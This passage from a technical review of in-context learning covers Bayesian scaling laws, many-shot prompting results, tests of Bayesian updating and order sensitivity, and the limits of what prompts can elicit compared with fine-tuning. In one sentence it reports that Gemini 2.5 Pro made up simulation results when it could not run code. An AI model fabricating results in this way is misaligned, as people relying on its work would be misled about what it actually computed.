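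The formula also covers only two-valued concepts, so the language model either follows the concept or does something else. Even in the test with three sentiment labels, the researchers measured only the probability of the relabelled answer. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and behaviour may change much earlier or later on a single prompt. It fails under strong steering, when answers drift towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini.

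### A scaling law with a ceiling

In the belief dynamics model, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour always approaches 1 as the prompt gets longer. That may be realistic for a persona, but most models will not answer every mathematics problem correctly, however many examples they are given. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula in which the probability can level off below 1.

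Suppose that each example has probability $P^+$ under the right task and $P^-$ under the alternatives, and that these have prior weights $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. If $n$ examples have the same probability and are independent given the task, their likelihoods are $(P^+)^n$ and $(P^-)^n$. The probability of the next example is the average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

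The coefficient $K$ measures how efficiently the model uses each example. Arora and colleagues added it because examples differ in length and in how informative they are.

With $P^+ = 0.8$, $P^- = 0.2$, $\rho^+ = 0.02$ and $K = 0.25$, the probability of a correct next example is 0.21 with no examples, 0.35 after 8, 0.70 after 16 and 0.79 after 24. It approaches but never exceeds 0.8. If $\rho^+$ were 0.2, the probability would already be 0.68 after 8 examples, but the limit would still be 0.8. If an evaluator could estimate $P^+$ from a short prompt, they would know roughly how far additional examples could raise the probability.

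The two formulas differ in how evidence accumulates. In the scaling law, the log odds in favour of the right task grow in proportion to $n$, so doubling the prior log odds against it doubles the number of examples needed to reach even odds. In the belief dynamics model with $\alpha = 0.5$, the same doubling quadruples that number. Both formulas come from Bayes' rule, so the rule alone does not determine how many examples a model needs.

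Arora and colleagues compared their law with three alternatives that do not come from a theory of inference. In a power law, the model's loss after $n$ examples is $C n^{-\alpha}$ plus a constant. A bounded power law also levels off when there are very few examples. A logistic law is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of $n$. They first tested all four laws on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues.

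The next table shows how well each law predicted the rest of a curve from its first part. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average actual probability. Each figure is an average over networks of five different depths.

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
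| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated best from the first 5% of the curve, which is the most useful case for an evaluator. With 10% of the curve, the simple power law was slightly better, and with half of it all four laws were equally good. The Bayesian law's fitted parameters still made sense. The estimated priors were roughly equal, as they should be after training on an equal mixture of five sources, and $K$ was generally higher when the examples were longer.

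Arora and colleagues then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included commonsense statements, logic questions and personas. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. These fits used the whole curve, so they do not show whether the Bayesian law would extrapolate better on real models.

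A good fit therefore does not show that a model is Bayesian. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but that laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. Stronger evidence would have to come from a prediction that the rival theories do not make.

### Disposition and skill

An instruction-tuned model already has the knowledge it needs to answer as a narcissist. It only has to say "Yes" or "No" in a way that it normally avoids. The persona curves therefore mostly measure a change in disposition (what the model tends to do) rather than skill (how well it can do a task when it tries). The same holds for behaviours that post-training has made rare, which can return when a prompt contains enough examples. Based on their fits, Arora and colleagues attribute the rarity to a lower prior on such behaviours rather than to lost knowledge.

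In the scaling law, disposition corresponds to $\rho^+$ and skill to $P^+$. The law keeps $P^+$ fixed however many examples the prompt contains, so it cannot represent a model that gets better at the task itself as it reads. The relabelled sentiment task falls somewhere between a change in disposition and a gain in skill, because the model has to learn a new pairing of labels and meanings but can already tell good financial news from bad.

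The logic questions in Arora and colleagues' tests come closer to measuring skill. On these questions, the four laws had almost identical errors for Llama 3.1 405B, between 0.1148 and 0.1149. That would happen if the curve were nearly flat and the remaining error were noise, and the choice of law would then hardly matter.

On a benchmark, a change in disposition can look like a gain in skill. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found this in the usual scoring of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The zero-shot prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but the scoring software took the last number in the response as the answer, so it marked some correct answers as wrong. Examples raised the score partly because they led models to give the answer as the last number.

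When the researchers replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B, a recent model, did not noticeably fall, so the content of the examples hardly mattered for this model. But older models such as Llama 2 7B still gained from intact examples after the researchers corrected the scoring, so the examples probably supplied reasoning steps that these models could not produce on their own.

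An example can also bias a model towards one answer. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small open models on whether one sentence follows from another. For most models, the label of a single example significantly affected the score. A few examples that represented each possible label generally did as well as a larger set, as one would expect if examples mainly show which answers are possible.

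### Many-shot curves on capability benchmarks

Many-shot prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, became practical as context windows grew. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal, Avi Singh and others reported that such prompts could compete with fine-tuning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says later work confirmed that classification improves reliably with more examples and becomes less sensitive to their order. Chung and colleagues found a less regular pattern when the examples contained worked reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy for different numbers of examples in their original order.

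| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

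With eight times as many examples, GPT-5.2 improved by about 5 points on questions about detective stories but gained almost nothing on mathematics. Qwen3-14B showed no gain in geometry until the prompt had more than 64 examples, so an evaluator who stopped at 64 would have missed a gain of 7 points. When Chung and colleagues arranged the same examples so that the topic changed more smoothly from one to the next, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose more gradually and ended slightly higher, so the late jump does not necessarily mean that the model passed a crossover point.

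The order of the examples affected GPT-5.2's geometry score more than their number did. It scored 81.2% with 16 examples in the smoother order, which was higher than its score with 128 examples in either order. Chung and colleagues also found that accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more between random orders as the number of examples grew. Neither formula includes the order of examples, so an evaluator who tries only one order could easily mistake the effect of a bad order for a plateau.

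Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn procedures from many examples. To test this, they kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the worked solutions with a copy of the first one. This did not lower accuracy with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with the original solutions and by 8.1 points with the copied ones. The models may have learned something from the solutions, but most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from something else.

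Another of their results also points to disposition. Models did better with demonstrations they had written themselves than with the dataset's own solutions, even when all the self-written demonstrations had wrong final answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Demonstrations with wrong answers can hardly have taught the model the correct mathematics, but they may have helped by showing reasoning in a form that the model could easily continue.

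Worked examples can also make models much less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models detailed solutions to problems closely related to each test question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one such example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes treated the test question as the same problem as the example and copied steps that did not apply. This is compatible with the gains Chung and colleagues found, because their results on reasoning tasks also got worse when they chose the examples most similar to the question.

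Examples are more useful when the task depends on a convention that the model can't guess. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) tested how well models classify what happens in classroom discussions. Adding examples raised Claude Opus 4.5's chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels from 0.48 to 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.57. GPT-5 gained less. The examples probably showed the models how the human labellers distinguished the categories.

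*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a task with no such convention to learn, predicting which of two research ideas would do better. Giving the model three examples changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, though this doesn't rule out a gain from more examples.

Even on unfamiliar material, extra examples often stop helping early. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (2026) tested models on labelling the parts of words in Jungar Tuvan, an endangered language. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score peaked at 0.658 with 10 examples and fell to 0.626 with 20. The researchers added the most similar examples first, so the later ones may have been less relevant. But *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that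 performance on open-ended tasks tended to keep improving from 4 to 128 randomly chosen examples, perhaps because answers to these tasks are longer and contain more information.

The rest of the prompt also affects how many examples a model needs. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 64 labelled rows from a table and asked them to classify a new row. The models needed fewer examples only when the prompt also included both the real column names and a plain-language description of the task. With only one of the two, the models sometimes did worse than with neither, particularly when the prompt contained many examples.

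Training can change how well a model uses long prompts. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that increasing the number of examples from 8 to 512 on tabular data improved accuracy by about 1.8% for o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini, while a language model with additional training on many-shot prompts gained more than 15%. If a model's accuracy stops rising as examples are added, more examples of the same kind will probably not help that model, but they might still help after further training.

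## Tests of whether the inference follows Bayes' rule

Because fitted curves cannot show whether a model is Bayesian, researchers also check for behaviour that Bayes' rule forbids. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian model must give the same prediction in any order. Its prediction must also stay the same on average when it generates further examples and conditions on them. Language models fail both tests to some degree, so an evaluator needs to know how much the failures affect scores.

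### A clinical trial with imagined patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate both requirements with a headache drug trial. A company plans to give the new drug to 50 patients and ibuprofen to another 50, and to record who is free of symptoms after four hours. After 50 results, it wants to know whether it can stop early. It puts those results into a prompt, has a language model generate the 50 missing results one at a time, and repeats this many times to see how the full trial would turn out on average.

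The patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results is equally probable. De Finetti's theorem shows that a model treats data as exchangeable exactly when its predictions are those of Bayesian inference about some latent quantity, where the results are independent given that quantity. If reordering the patients changes the model's predictions, the model is not doing Bayesian inference of this kind.

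The second requirement is the martingale property. For every $k$,

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

The left side is the prediction for the next patient after $n$ results. The right side is the prediction for a later patient, averaged over everything the model might generate in between.

Suppose three of the first four patients on the drug recover, and the reasoner initially treated all recovery rates as equally probable. Its predicted probability that the fifth patient recovers is then 4/6, or 2/3. If it imagines that this patient recovers, its prediction for the sixth rises to 5/7, and if not, it falls to 4/7. The first case has a probability of 2/3, so the average prediction is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3. The imagined patient adds no information because the reasoner generated it from what it already believed. If a language model's average prediction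 changes, the model is treating data it generated as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. In the trial, the predicted recovery rate would then depend on whether the company generated patient 51 or patient 100 first.

### Three experiments on synthetic data

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each prompt contained data from one of three processes the researchers had chosen. The first was a coin that landed heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the second drew numbers from a normal distribution. The third produced short texts about patients, who had a disease with probability 0.7 if they showed a symptom and 0.3 if they did not. The models then generated many continuations, called sample paths, of each prompt.

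Two statistics measured violations of the martingale property. One compares the average of earlier and later values in the paths. The other checks whether an earlier value predicts a later change, which it should not:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z_{n'+k+1} - Z_{n'+1})\,Z_{n'} \mid Z_{1:n}\big] = 0.$$

The researchers computed the same statistics for a standard Bayesian model and checked whether each language model fell within its 95% range.

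Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. The models did worse in the other experiments, even on short paths. Given 100 numbers from a normal distribution, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when generating 50 more, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient texts.

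A third statistic measured uncertainty. For each path, the researchers estimated the coin's bias from the generated flips, then measured the spread of the middle half of these estimates. For a Bayesian model, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

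Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, which is hard to dispute if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. However, long paths are a harsh test of approximately Bayesian inference, because each generated value becomes part of the prompt for the next. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model goes off course with probability $p$ at each step, it does so at least once in $m$ steps with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. For $p$ = 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

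Even a network trained to track a Bayesian answer becomes less accurate on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20-token sequences from hidden Markov models. The error in its uncertainty was below 0.0001 bits at 20 tokens, about 0.01 at 30 and 0.03 at 50. A few-shot prompt contains real examples instead of the model's own output, so failures on long paths that the model generates matter less for a benchmark than they would for the drug company.

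### Biased starting points and short memories

If a model starts from a poor prior, its predictions can be wrong even if it updates correctly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, examined the prior and the updating separately in open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. Telling base models how biased the coin was hardly helped, since they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better. Showing example flips worked better than describing the bias. As few as three flips in the prompt brought the predictions substantially closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 did not close the gap completely.

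To study the updates themselves, the researchers made sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the models with a Bayesian rule that keeps a running count of heads, $\alpha$, and of tails, $\beta$, and predicts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Before adding each new flip, the rule multiplies both counts by a discount $\gamma$:

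$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + \mathbb{1}[\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + \mathbb{1}[\text{tails}].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, every flip counts equally, as it should for a coin that never changes. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Because the counts can't total much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the base version behaved as if it had only about eight flips of evidence, and the tuned version about two.

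Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but a memory of two flips implies a large one. With any discount, recent examples count for more, so order matters. The model's uncertainty also stops shrinking once old flips fade as fast as new ones arrive. This could help explain the slow rates that Falck and colleagues found, although the two studies tested mostly different models.

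Discounting older evidence is not always a mistake. The coin in this experiment did change, and ordinary documents change topic, so a reasoner that expects its source to change should trust recent evidence more. Further training can also teach a model when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's answers in psychology experiments by shuffling the earlier trials 50 times. Shuffling hardly affected predictions of similarity judgements, where the order of trials carried no information, but it did affect predictions of choices between payments, where each offer depended on the previous answer.

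### Bayesian on average over orders

Small networks trained on artificial tasks come close to the Bayesian ideal, as described earlier, even when the tasks come from more than one family. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on two families of linear rules with ten coefficients. The first coefficient was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, while the rest were random. The ideal prediction for a prompt $P$ is

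$$M(P) = \beta_1 M_1(P) + \beta_2 M_2(P),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the best predictions within each family and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the families' posterior weights. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched the ideal predictor's at every prompt length, and so did the coefficients implied by its answers. In a simpler regression test, the order of the examples made no difference.

Panwar and colleagues argue that such a network need not identify the task before solving it. As examples accumulate, the same formula shifts weight between the families and improves the prediction within each. They also found that the network's biases came from its training data. It favoured slowly varying functions when these had been common in training, and rapidly varying ones when the researchers reversed the mix. A prior should behave this way, but they acknowledge that the order sensitivity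 of real language models calls for a more nuanced account.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, offer one. They point out that log loss penalises a model for bad predictions on the sequence it reads, and not for what it would have predicted had the examples come in another order. Let $b$ be the ideal prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction with the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. Then

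$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0.$$

The left side is the average extra loss from using a single order. $J$ is the part of that loss that averaging over orders would remove, so it measures how much order sensitivity adds to the loss.

In sequences of 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, lost only 0.020 bits per prediction compared with the ideal, and the 14B version lost 0.011. With that much data, a predictor that used the observed frequencies would have done about as well, so short prompts are more informative. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the 7B model's average prediction was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies. Frequencies are easy to beat here because they give zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared yet.

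This argument relies heavily on averaging over orders. Averaging lowers the log loss of any predictor whose output varies with order, whether or not it is Bayesian, and a user who sends one prompt gets the prediction for only one order. The results support the claim that these models come close to Bayesian prediction on simple sequences, but they do not justify dismissing the models' dependence on order.

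Chlon and colleagues traced that dependence to positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position. Small networks trained without them made the same prediction whatever the order of the demonstrations, and *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) left them out of its network for this reason. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count at each demonstration in Qwen2.5 7B, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, and log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. The same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 in a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, so positional encodings also let a model use order when it matters.

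### Newer models and explicit reasoning

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but that the models still updated too little. They measured prior, likelihood and posterior separately in base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, they checked how the statement "I prefer reading social observers" changed the relative probability that the writer's favourite author was Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. They then compared the change in log odds with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. The correlation was stronger in larger models, reaching 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

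If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, a plot of actual changes against expected ones would have a slope of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.46. In the earlier example of city lists, "Turkey: Istanbul" should raise the weight on largest cities from 10% to 50%. With a slope of 0.46, the weight would rise only to 23%, so the model would need more examples than the rule implies. Imran and colleagues suspect the slope was low partly because their evidence sentences were improbable text, so it may be closer to 1 for more natural prompts.

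*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested commercial models on pairs of numbers generated by one of two equally likely kinds of rule. All the models became more certain as they saw more pairs, and their weights on the two kinds of rule moved in the right direction. But the average error in those weights was 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.004 for a small network trained on the task. The most recent of the three did worst, so general capability does not guarantee good calibration.

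Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each answer the same question many times, with their own earlier answers visible. The average prediction drifted over about the first five answers and then settled, but settled predictions can be much less accurate than a direct answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama scored 78.0% when asked directly and only 50.0% when the researchers averaged a long run of repeated answers. Starting the run with five answers the model had given independently brought the score back to 78.0%.

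*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to reasoning. It measures a model's belief before and after it reasons and checks whether the initial belief predicts the direction of change, which it should not do for a Bayesian reasoner. If confident beliefs regularly become more confident, the model is entrenching its opinion instead of weighing evidence.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that reasoning made the largest difference. They invented families of proteins and experiments, gave the models all the relevant probabilities, and asked for the posterior after each of six experimental results. Even recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 were far from the right answer without reasoning, but almost exact with it. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian agent. In a harder version that requires simulation, Gemini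 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but when given a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These models were given the formula's inputs and worked out the answer in words, so their success does not show that they infer tasks from examples in the same way. Like other skills, the one Filbry and colleagues tested has an elicitation gap. A test without reasoning or tools would have badly underestimated how well these models can apply Bayes' rule. Results also depended on whether the questions shared a chat. When the researchers asked for related forecasts in separate chats, the probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of check. In a single chat, Gemma 4 31B contradicted itself in only one of 30 cases.

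### What order and formatting do to scores

A change in probabilities affects a benchmark score only if it changes the chosen answer. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B 1,200 questions from MMLU, each with the same eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. The probability of the right answer varied between orders with a standard deviation of 0.016. Accuracy averaged 69.9% for a single order and was 70.1% when predictions were averaged across orders, a difference that could be chance. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order. Picking the best order for each question, which would require knowing the answers, would therefore have gained at most 40 questions, or 3.3 points.

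The order of demonstrations can matter more when they contain worked reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the geometry tests by Chung and colleagues. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of order for each type of task.

Formatting has caused much larger swings. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied details such as separators, spacing and capitalisation in few-shot prompts, but not the content. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B, now an old model, differed by up to 76 points between formats on a single task. Wording appears to matter less for reasoning models such as o3 Mini, which gained almost nothing from better prompts in the medical test by Aali and colleagues. But that test changed the instructions and examples, so it does not show how sensitive o3 Mini is to spacing or separators.

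If formatting is evidence about the source of a text, as the inference account suggests, a format $F$ adds a fixed term to the log odds of task $B$ over task $A$:

$$\log \frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(F \mid A)}.$$

This fits the large gain that Reynolds and McDonell got from the labels "French:" and "English:", which make translation a much more probable task.

If all formatting acted as evidence about the task, its effect should fade as demonstrations add evidence of their own, and models trained on similar web text should do best with similar formats. Sclar and colleagues found instead that large differences between formats remained with more demonstrations, in larger models and after instruction tuning, and that the formats that suited one model were only weakly related to those that suited another. Labels that name the task probably do act as evidence, but much of the effect of spacing and separators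 looks like noise that the theory does not explain. An evaluator can account for that noise by testing several formats and reporting the range, but cannot use the theory to predict which format will score best.

### Gradient descent as a rival account

According to the main rival to the inference account, a transformer runs a learning algorithm as it processes a prompt. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from some weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the examples. In the rival account, a trained transformer does something similar in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt), while its own weights stay fixed.

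Linear regression shows how this could work. Suppose the rule to learn is $y = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ and the algorithm starts from $\mathbf{w} = 0$. One step of size $\eta$ on the squared error gives

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction for } \mathbf{x} \text{ is } \; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(\mathbf{x}_i^\top \mathbf{x}).$$

In linear regression, one step of gradient descent from zero weights gives a prediction that is a sum of the earlier outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. An attention head also sums information from earlier tokens, weighted by how well each matches the current token, so a simplified head can carry out the step exactly. Further layers can carry out further steps. Panwar and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald, which found that transformers with one or a few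 layers behave like gradient descent on linear regression.

Changing the prompt length can distinguish the accounts, but reordering the examples cannot, because a step that uses all examples at once also gives the same result in any order. Suppose that every input is 1, every output is 2, and both the noise and the prior on $w$ have a variance of 1. After 1, 4 and 9 examples, the Bayesian estimates of $w$ are 1, 1.6 and 1.8, while a single gradient step with $\eta = 0.5$ gives 1, 4 and 9. A network limited to one fixed step can therefore match the Bayesian answer at one prompt length but not at all of them.

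The accounts also differ on what the learner assumes before it sees any examples. Plain gradient descent on a linear rule cannot represent the assumption that the first coefficient is either 3 or −3. Transformers that Panwar and colleagues trained on a mixture of these two kinds of rule matched the Bayesian predictor, which does represent it. Another test is whether the model keeps a range of possible rules, as a Bayesian predictor does, or ends with a single best rule, as gradient descent does. Chlon and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B continue lists of paired numbers. Its predictions were closer to the full Bayesian answer than to those of the single best-fitting line in 95% of cases with four examples and in 86% with 16.

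Results on new tasks favour the rival account, in which the network runs a learning algorithm. A Bayesian predictor can never learn a task to which it gives zero prior weight, whereas a learning algorithm needs only the examples. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on functions that each combined ten of 55 possible features. Networks trained on few combinations did badly on unseen ones, while those trained on many did about as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones, although they did worse on the familiar ones than networks trained on few. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues, described earlier, also learned new tasks once their training was varied enough.

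Panwar and colleagues suggest that the gradient descent and Bayesian accounts may be compatible, because gradient descent could be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can compute. This would explain why shallow transformers resemble gradient descent and deeper ones come closer to the Bayesian answer. It remains a hypothesis, and all the direct comparisons use numerical problems. In a language task, such as translation with three example sentences in the prompt, it is unclear what error the model would be reducing.

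The accounts disagree most about how an evaluator should interpret a low score on an unfamiliar task. The gradient-descent account, like the teaching view described earlier, predicts that more examples should keep raising the score. The number of layers limits the gain, because it limits how many gradient-descent steps the network can carry out.

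## What no prompt can reach

On the inference account, a prompt can only shift probability between tasks that a model has already learned. Some tasks are therefore out of reach of any prompt, and the model can perform them only after further training. If an evaluator keeps rewriting the prompt for such a task, the score will level off below what the same model could achieve after fine-tuning.

### When an ideal prompt exists

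Genewein and colleagues worked out which targets a prompt can reach. They treat the prompt as evidence given to an ideal Bayesian predictor, which models approach when trained on log loss. The prompt changes this predictor's posterior over tasks but not its predictions under each task, which come from pretraining.

If the target is a single task with a prior probability above zero, some hard prompt (one made of ordinary tokens) can bring the predictions arbitrarily close to ideal, as long as it is long enough to concentrate the posterior on that task.

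This guarantee does not cover a target that is a mixture of tasks, because a long prompt usually pushes the posterior towards one of them. It also does not cover a task that has zero prior probability and requires behaviour unlike any task in training. A coin with a bias that never came up in training does not fall under this second exception if training included coins with almost the same bias.

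### One coin and two coins

Suppose that a predictor has learned from coins of every possible bias, all equally common. After $L$ flips with $h$ heads, its probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{h+1}{L+2}.$$

Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of three tails, the predictor gives heads a probability of 1/5, which is correct. But if the next flip is a head, the prediction jumps to 2/6, or 0.33, although the coin hasn't changed. A prompt with 19 heads in 98 flips also gives 0.2, and a further head moves it only to 0.208. The longer prompt is better because it also makes the predictor more certain of the bias.

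Now suppose the target is an even mixture of sequences from a 20% coin and sequences from an 80% coin. An ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and infers from the first few flips which coin produced the sequence. The table compares its predictions after a run of heads with those of the predictor that learned from all biases, which is tested without a prompt and with a prompt of three heads and three tails.

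| Heads in a row | Ideal for the two coins | All biases, no prompt | All biases, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The right prediction never passes 0.8, because neither coin is more biased than that. Without a prompt, the predictor reaches 0.92 after ten heads, since it still gives weight to coins that nearly always land heads. The balanced prompt prevents this but makes the predictor too slow to adjust to either coin. A prompt of mostly heads would suit the 80% coin but make predictions worse for the other.

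Under a uniform prior, the posterior has a single peak no matter how the flips land, while this target requires two, at 0.2 and 0.8. A longer prompt does not help, because the posterior narrows as the prompt grows, with a variance of at most $1/(4n)$ after $n$ flips.

Genewein and colleagues note some exceptions. If the training data had contained only the two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both equally probable. An unusual prompt can even make a predictor less certain. If 99% of the coins in training were fair and 1% always landed tails, a prompt of seven tails would raise the probability of a trick coin from 1% to 56%, close to an even mixture.

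### Testing prompts against changes to the weights

To see whether trained networks have the same limits, Genewein and colleagues trained a small LSTM and a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias. They then adapted each network to one of the two targets using sequences of 50 flips and tested it on sequences of up to 200 flips.

Four of their methods put a prefix of length 6 in front of the sequence. For hard prompts, they tried all 64 possible prefixes. The other three methods used gradient descent to tune vectors. The vectors held probabilities for the two tokens in one method, any two numbers in another, and 128 numbers in soft prompting, which bypasses the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Five further methods changed the weights. Four of these changed the input layer, the output layer, both, or the whole network, and the fifth applied low-rank adaptation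 to the transformer only.

For the single 20% coin, soft prompts reached the optimum in both networks, and no other kind of prefix did. The hard prompts failed partly because they were short. After a six-flip prompt, the ideal predictor can start at 0.125 or 0.25 but not at 0.2, and the next few flips easily move its prediction. The theory guarantees a good hard prompt only if the prompt is long enough, so this result does not contradict it.

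No prefix method reached the optimum for the mixture. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors helped only slightly. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did low-rank adaptation of the transformer. Both networks could therefore represent the optimal predictor, even though no tested prefix elicited it.

Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for untrained networks with random weights. The LSTM hardly improved. The transformer came close to the optimum on the mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 flips used in tuning. The researchers tuned the prompt on 256,000 sequences, so the prompt itself can carry a lot of information about the task. A good result with a soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the task in pretraining. An evaluator who uses soft prompts to find out what a model has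 learned could repeat the tuning on an untrained copy as a control.

### Good prompts that look wrong

Even when a good hard prompt exists, it may not look like the task. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) searched exhaustively for the best prompts for more than 1,000 predictors of binary sequences. In one case, the training data came from two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, and the target was the 70% coin.

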